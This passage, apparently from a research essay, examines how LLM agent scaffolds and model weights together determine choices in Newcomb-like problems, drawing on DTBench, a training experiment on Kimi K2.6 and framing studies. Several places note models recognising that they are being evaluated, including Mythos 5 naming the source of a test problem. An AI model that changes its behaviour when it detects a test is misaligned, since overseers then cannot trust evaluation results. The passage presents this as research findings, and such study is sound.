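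One reply is to attribute the decision theory to something narrower than the weights. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users talk to a virtual entity tied to the thread of a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin consider both the model running in a single conversation and the personas, or characters, that a model adopts to be strong candidates. Smolin and Wilder found some support for distinguishing conversations. When they had two models reason about the same case several times, about half of the variation in the stated probabilities depended on which reasoning text preceded them.

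The narrower view makes the model's endorsement of one-boxing easier to attribute to a particular entity, but it doesn't explain the act. The loop scores each action in a separate call, so by this standard each score comes from a different entity, and none of these entities compares the two scores. A stable persona might appear in every call, but it would only supply the scores.

Interpretationist philosophers hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires if attributing them predicts its actions well enough. Smolin and Wilder cite Goldstein and Lederman for a version that also assumes the system is rational. By this standard, the loop would follow CDT if CDT predicted its choices better than the alternatives. The model's conversation would just be more behaviour to predict, and the interpreter would have to decide whether to predict the loop and the chatbot together.

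This standard may not give a unique answer, because several theories can fit the same choices. An interpretationist can reply that a theory must also predict choices in cases that haven't occurred. If the predictor's accuracy fell to 50%, an ordinary EDT agent would switch to taking both boxes, while a program that always took one box would not. If two theories still agreed on every possible choice, an interpretationist might deny that any further fact distinguished them.

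Calling the loop a CDT agent may also be unnecessary. Critics of interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett object that, on their view, thermometers would have beliefs. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe the interpretationists' reply that such an attribution counts only if it explains the system better than treating it as an artifact does. The selector plainly takes the highest score, so the CDT label adds something only if it helps predict the scores, which come from the weights.

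**The system may have no decision theory if its parts don't cohere.** It recommends one action in conversation and carries out the other in the loop. Beckmann and Butlin list coherent beliefs and desires among Chalmers's criteria for identifying who or what a user is talking to. They also report that Register thinks having interests requires a baseline of coherence in desires or values. Neither Chalmers nor Register applies the coherence requirement to decision theories, but someone could.

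This standard may be too strict. People also argue for one action and take another, and their answers change with the wording of a question, yet we still explain their choices by what they believe and want. Smolin and Wilder make this point about beliefs. The system also takes both boxes every time it runs, and answering "none" seems to leave out this regularity, which any predictor would want to know.

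The person who answers "none" can accept the regularity and still object to the label, because people may use it to predict the system's other decisions. In the contract example from Everitt and colleagues, a CDT agent pays $300,000 before the prediction to commit itself to one-boxing, and an EDT agent refuses. Someone told that this system follows CDT would expect it to pay. But the scaffold might send decisions about contracts straight to the model, without the causal scoring prompt, and the model might refuse. Until someone has traced how the system makes its other decisions, it is safer to say that it takes both boxes when the causal prompt scores the actions.

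## Testing the whole system

A system may not carry out the calculation its code specifies, because the model can misread a prompt, return a number in an odd format or answer from a view it learned in training. Testing the whole system can reveal these errors, which tracing the code would miss. Most published tests of decision theory in AI put questions to a model directly, with no scaffold. They are still a useful place to start, because every call in a scaffold goes to such a model.

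### What models know and what they favour

DTBench is a set of 537 multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems, most of them written by Oesterheld. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, 407 of the questions test capabilities and 130 probe attitudes. The capability questions have objectively correct answers, for instance about what CDT would recommend in some scenario, and random guessing would score 40% on them. The attitude questions test, for example, whether the model recommends one-boxing, and have no correct answers.

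*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 got 98% of the capability part right, and puts the highest achievable score at or very near 100%. A leading model's choice in Newcomb's problem is therefore unlikely to come from misunderstanding the theories.

Models that score higher on the first part of DTBench, which measures capability, tend to give more answers that agree with EDT and fewer that agree with CDT. In the benchmark's 2026 tests, the correlation across all models was about 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. It was 0.97 among Anthropic's models and 0.55 among OpenAI's. Nobody knows the cause. For Anthropic's flagship models, the preference for EDT correlates just as strongly with release date, so anything that changed steadily in Anthropic's training over those years could explain it.

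"Agrees with EDT" is also a loose description, because EDT and FDT give the same answer to nearly all of the attitude questions. When researchers asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to name the correct decision theory, each named FDT in 100 of 100 samples. Some attitude questions also measure other things. One asks whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that her new agent will learn to behave as CDT recommends. "No" counts as the CDT answer, but a model could answer no because it thinks assistants needn't report such things.

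Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same weights, reports that agreement with EDT rose when the models spent more computation on each question. In 102 transcripts, Mythos 5 explicitly worked out what FDT or a closely related theory would recommend. In 90 of them, it concluded that FDT and EDT agreed, and it always chose that answer. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT, and it chose that answer in 10. Anthropic had no expert labels for what FDT recommends on these questions, so these counts rely on the model's own account of the theory.

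One of the transcripts concerns a problem called XOR Blackmail, in which a scandal would cost the agent $150 million. A perfect predictor sends the agent a letter demanding $100 million in only two cases: there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. Once the letter has arrived, paying is evidence that there is no scandal, so EDT compares a loss of $100 million with a loss of $150 million and pays. CDT refuses, because paying doesn't prevent a scandal. FDT also refuses, because it compares policies. If scandals happen 10% of the time, a policy of paying loses 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 150 = $105 million on average, while a policy of refusing loses 0.1 × 150 = $15 million. Mythos 5 refused. It also named the paper by Yudkowsky and Soares that the problem came from and noted the expected answer. Anthropic acknowledges that awareness of being tested may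 have influenced the choice.

A newer model may have different attitudes, and developers don't always publish evaluations of them. The contents of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September, list no decision-theory evaluation.

### Training Kimi K2.6 to defect against itself

Training can move a model's attitudes even when nobody intends it to. An experiment in 2026 demonstrated this with Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The researchers trained it on the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which a model plays against another instance with the same weights and the same prompt. Each chooses without seeing the other's choice. In the basic version, the payoffs to the two players are:

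| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Model cooperates | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Model defects | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

CDT recommends defecting, and EDT recommends cooperating if the model is certain that the twin will match its choice.

With less certainty, EDT's recommendation depends on the information the model has about itself. Suppose it treats its probability of cooperating as equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Then cooperating raises the probability that the twin cooperates to 2/3, and defecting lowers it to 1/3. Cooperating is worth 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−1) = 1/3, and defecting is worth 1/3 × 2 = 2/3, so EDT recommends defecting. It also recommends defecting if the model has its exact rate of cooperation from a log, because its choice then gives no further evidence about the twin. An increase in defection alone would therefore be weak evidence of a move towards CDT. The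 researchers also questioned the model about decision theory.

They wrote 32 versions of the game, about vendors setting prices, boats fishing a lake or haiku that may mention a river. Some versions raised the reward for defecting against a cooperator from 2 to 10. None of the 32 contained words such as "prisoner", "defect" or "Newcomb", but Kimi still reliably recognised the set-up.

The training worked on groups of 16 runs of the same prompt. Each run's grade was the average payoff that its action would earn against the other 15, and the training reinforced each run according to how far its grade was above or below the group's average. Suppose 12 runs cooperate and 4 defect:

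- A cooperator faces 11 cooperators and 4 defectors, and its grade is (11 − 4) / 15 = 0.47.
- A defector faces 12 cooperators and 3 defectors, and its grade is (12 × 2) / 15 = 1.60.
- The group's average is 0.75, so the training makes cooperation less likely and defection more likely.

With these payoffs, a defector's grade is 1.13 points higher than a cooperator's in any group that contains both. Like CDT, the grading compares one run's actions while holding the other 15 runs' actions fixed, although all 16 runs came from the same weights. Each run earns 0 if all 16 defect, but would have earned 1 if all 16 had cooperated. When all 16 act alike, though, their grades are equal, so training reinforces neither action.

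Training stopped after 70 steps, when the model's behaviour had settled. In a version about two market stalls, Kimi at first held its price, reasoning that an identical instance would match its choice. By the end of training, it cut its price, reasoning that this was the dominant strategy.

The change carried over to questions about theory. In 1,000 samples, the trained model was 3.4 times as likely as the original to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way, a net change equal to about 32% of the answers that had agreed only with EDT. Only 3 of the 24 concerned prisoner's dilemmas against copies, while 7 involved a predictor. The trained model still answered nearly 90% of the capability questions correctly, so it had not simply forgotten the theories.

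The researchers present this as a demonstration that the effect is possible. They used a very simple environment and a design that would show the effect cheaply. Companies are unlikely to train models on games that mirror the twin prisoner's dilemma so directly, and in more general multi-agent training the pressure towards CDT may be weaker and noisier. Developers might also override it easily with other training. But they may do far more multi-agent training than the researchers did here. The researchers have no good estimate of how large the effect would be in a commercial model.

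### How wording changes the answer

The trained Kimi also shows how much a result can depend on the question. It answered yes in 18 of 20 samples when asked whether cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational, up from none before training. But when asked whether LessWrong, a forum where many users favour cooperating, recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, it returned to its earlier view and answered yes in none of 20.

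Other models are also sensitive to the prompt. In one informal test, Claude Fable took both boxes under the default wording and one box when told to disregard the consensus among philosophers. Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?* reports that the philosopher David Freeborn gave several models a survey designed for professional philosophers. He warns that their stated positions may be inconsistent and "may shift under conversational pressure".

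*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) measured the effect of wording across 82 models. Each model responded 20 times to each of two logically equivalent descriptions of a vote in which its own interest conflicted with the group's. The models chose a particular option in 4.3% of replies to one description and 68.8% of replies to the other. This 64.5-point difference from wording alone is larger than most of the differences an engineer would hope to detect between decision theories.

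*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on a prisoner's dilemma that included a score, from 0% to 100%, for how similar the other player was. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, and switched to full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, often giving the causal argument that it couldn't control the other player's decision. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of samples at 80% similarity but in none at 100%. When the prompt named a benchmark as the source of the score, however, Haiku's cooperation rose steadily with similarity. With only 10 samples per setting, small differences mean little, but the differences described here are large.

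Some of this cooperation had little to do with evidence. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 also responded to similarity scores generated by random coin tosses, which can't predict how the other player will choose. An engineer who observed only the cooperation, without checking where the scores came from, might wrongly credit these models with evidential reasoning.

### From a stated view to a choice

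Even if a model's view is steady, it may not affect the system's action, because the scaffold may never prompt the model for it. Suppose a programmer puts Mythos 5 in a loop that requests a separate forecast for each action, and runs it on XOR Blackmail after the letter has arrived. The predictor is perfect, so the model should forecast no scandal if the system pays and a certain scandal if it refuses. Given these correct forecasts, the code would compare a loss of $100 million from paying with a loss of $150 million from refusing, and pay. Mythos 5 worked out the same two figures in its transcript and rejected paying.

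A model's scores can also favor a different option from the one the model would choose. In an informal test in early 2026, seven models all took one box in Newcomb's problem. The tester then replaced the $1,000,000 with $1,001. Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.2 both calculated that, with a 99% accurate predictor, taking one box would yield about $990 on average and taking both would yield about $1,010. DeepSeek switched to taking both, while Grok still took one. If Grok had supplied these figures as scores in the eight-line loop, the selector would have picked the higher one and taken both boxes.

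None of these studies tested a complete scaffold, with its own scorer and selector, on Newcomb-like problems, and there may be no published study that has. An engineer who needs to know how such a system behaves will probably have to test it.

### Crossing two models with four programs

To separate the effects of the weights and the code, the engineer should vary both, using two models with opposite leanings and several programs that use them differently. The original Kimi K2.6 and the version trained to defect would be a natural pair, because they differ in little besides that training. Two unrelated models would also differ in arithmetic and formatting. But the trained Kimi kept many of its EDT answers, so the engineer should first confirm that the two models lean in opposite directions on the test's prompts.

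Each program receives the same description of Newcomb's problem. The first two use forecasts, the third uses direct scores and the fourth takes a majority vote:

```
action-free:       p  = model("How likely is it that the opaque box is full?")
                   one = p × 1,000,000
                   two = p × 1,000,000 + 1,000

action-dependent:  p1 = model("How likely, given that the system takes one box?")
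                   p2 = model("How likely, given that the system takes both?")
                   one = p1 × 1,000,000
                   two = p2 × 1,000,000 + 1,000

direct scores:     one = model("How good would taking one box be, in dollars?")
                   two = model("How good would taking both be, in dollars?")

vote:              one = number of 25 replies that take one box
                   two = number of 25 replies that take both

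every program:     carry out the option with the higher number
```

Suppose the first model one-boxes in 60% of single replies and the second in 40%. The predictions for the eight cells are:

| Program | Model that leans to one box | Model that leans to two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Action-free forecasts | Two boxes | Two boxes |
| Action-dependent forecasts | One box | One box |
| Direct scores | One box | Two boxes |
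| Vote over 25 replies | One box in 85% of runs | Two boxes in 85% of runs |

The first row follows from the arithmetic, since the value computed for two boxes is always 1,000 more than the value for one. In the second row, the system takes one box whenever p1 exceeds p2 by more than 0.001. The problem states the predictor's accuracy, so even a model that favours CDT should answer 90% and 10% when prompted for a conditional probability. This prediction is the least certain in the table, because a model could interpret "given that" as "if someone made the system do it" and return the same probability twice. The system would then take both boxes.

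The third prompt leaves the model to interpret "would", as in the eight-line loop. A model that leans toward taking one box should return something like the evidential scores, and one that leans toward taking both should return something like the causal scores, whose order noise can easily reverse. With the same errors as in the best-of-n example (a standard deviation of 10,000), the engineer would have to average about 540 scores per action for the system to take both boxes in 95% of runs. If the model does the arithmetic exactly each time, one score per action is enough.

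### How many runs to make

The engineer can't learn much from a single run about a cell in which the choice varies. The hardest part of the test is checking whether the vote raises the first model's one-boxing rate from 60% to 85%. If she trusts both figures and only wants to know which one describes a system, 30 runs are enough. She can conclude "85%" if the system takes one box in at least 23 of them, and "60%" otherwise. That rule gives the wrong answer about 4% of the time when the true rate is 60%, and 7% of the time when it is 85%.

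In practice she will have to measure both rates, one from single replies and one from votes. The usual formula for the number of runs in each group is

n = (1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)))² / (q − p)²,

where p and q are the two rates and m is their average. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With p = 0.60 and q = 0.85, n comes to 49. Replacing 0.84 with 1.28 raises the chance of detection to 90% and n to 65.

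One run of all four programs takes 30 calls to a model, 25 of them for the vote. Fifty runs with each of the two models take 3,000 calls, plus 100 single replies to measure the leanings. The calls have to be separate samples at the temperature the deployed system will use.

Because wording matters so much, the engineer should repeat the test with several descriptions of the problem and compare rates within each description before pooling them. Suppose a model one-boxes in 90% of replies to one wording and 30% of replies to another. Applied to the average of 60%, the formula for a vote would give 85%. But the vote one-boxes almost always under the first wording and in about 2% of runs under the second, for an average of 51%. The pooled figures would not show that the vote strengthened the model's leaning under both wordings.

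### Controls

**Recognised puzzles.** A model may repeat a familiar answer to Newcomb's problem without reasoning about this version. Changing the story helps a little, but Kimi still recognised prisoner's dilemmas when they were about haiku. A better control keeps the story and lowers the predictor's accuracy to 50%, where EDT also recommends taking both boxes. A model that still one-boxes is not using the accuracy it was given, so its answers in the main test are poor evidence that it follows any decision theory. In the action-dependent program, the same change should make the systems built on both models switch to taking both boxes.

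Searching the model's reasoning for the word "Newcomb" can miss runs in which the model noticed the test. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) checked 400 responses from each model for remarks about being in a test or an artificial scenario. Many responses contained no such remark even when the prompt said outright that the interaction was an evaluation, so the rate of these remarks is only a lower bound on how often models notice.

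**Missing candidates.** The four programs always give the selector both actions, so a model that rarely proposes one of them can't distort the result. If a deployed system lets the model write the list, the engineer should run the test again with the system's own proposer and log every list. If the system takes two boxes with the fixed list and one box with its own, the proposer is probably leaving two-boxing off the list. The engineer should also randomize the order of the two actions in both versions, because many programs keep the first candidate when scores are tied.

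**Failed parsing.** The code has to turn a reply into a number, and it can fail without an error message. If the model returns "$0.9 million" for taking one box and "$101,000" for taking two, a function that ignores the word "million" reads 0.9 and 101,000, and the system takes both boxes. If the function returns 0 whenever it finds no number, two failures produce a tie, and the choice then depends on the order of the options in the list.

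Before using a real model, the engineer can test the program with a stub, a few lines of code that return fixed replies. If the stub returns 900,000 for one-boxing and 101,000 for two-boxing, the direct-score program must take one box, and with the replies swapped it must take both. The stub should also return the awkward formats that appear in real logs. In the main test, failed runs should have their own column. Dropping them could bias the result, because one model may fail more often than the other, or more often for one action.

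### Reading the results

Suppose the results match the first two rows of the table, so that replacing action-free forecasts with action-dependent ones changes the choice under both models, while replacing the model changes nothing. Then the builder's request for forecasts and the arithmetic determine which boxes the system opens in these two programs. The model's own preference between the theories has no effect, so retraining it to favour another theory would probably not change the choice, whereas editing one prompt could reverse it. The weights still matter, because a model that could not give sensible conditional probabilities would break the second program.

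In the last two rows, by contrast, replacing the model changes the choice, while replacing direct scores with a vote affects only how reliably the system makes it. The code passes on the choice the model favours, so the system's behaviour in Newcomb's problem could change with the next model update, even if nobody changes the code. An engineer with such a system should repeat the test whenever the model or its prompt changes.

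The influence of the weights depends on the code around them. Changing the model shifts the one-boxing rate by 0, 0, 100 and 70 percentage points in the table's four rows. The average shift of 42.5 points would be misleading because it describes none of the programs.

If a cell doesn't match its prediction, the logged replies usually show why. When the action-dependent program takes both boxes, the two forecasts are the first thing to check. If they are equal, the model interpreted the prompt causally, and its leaning affected the choice through the forecasts. If they are 90% and 10%, the fault is in the code. An action-free program that takes one box almost certainly has a fault too, since no value of p can produce that choice. If all eight cells give the same action, the most likely explanations are a missing candidate, a parser that returns a default, or a veto downstream.

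Swapping one program for another changes the prompts as well as the arithmetic. To separate the two effects, the engineer can save a model's replies and run different code on them. For example, the action-dependent program's forecasts of 90% and 10% give expected payoffs of $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both, so the system takes one. If an added line of code averages the two forecasts and uses 50% for both actions, the expected payoffs become $500,000 and $501,000, and the system takes both boxes. The model, prompts and replies are the same in each case, so the added line must have changed the choice.
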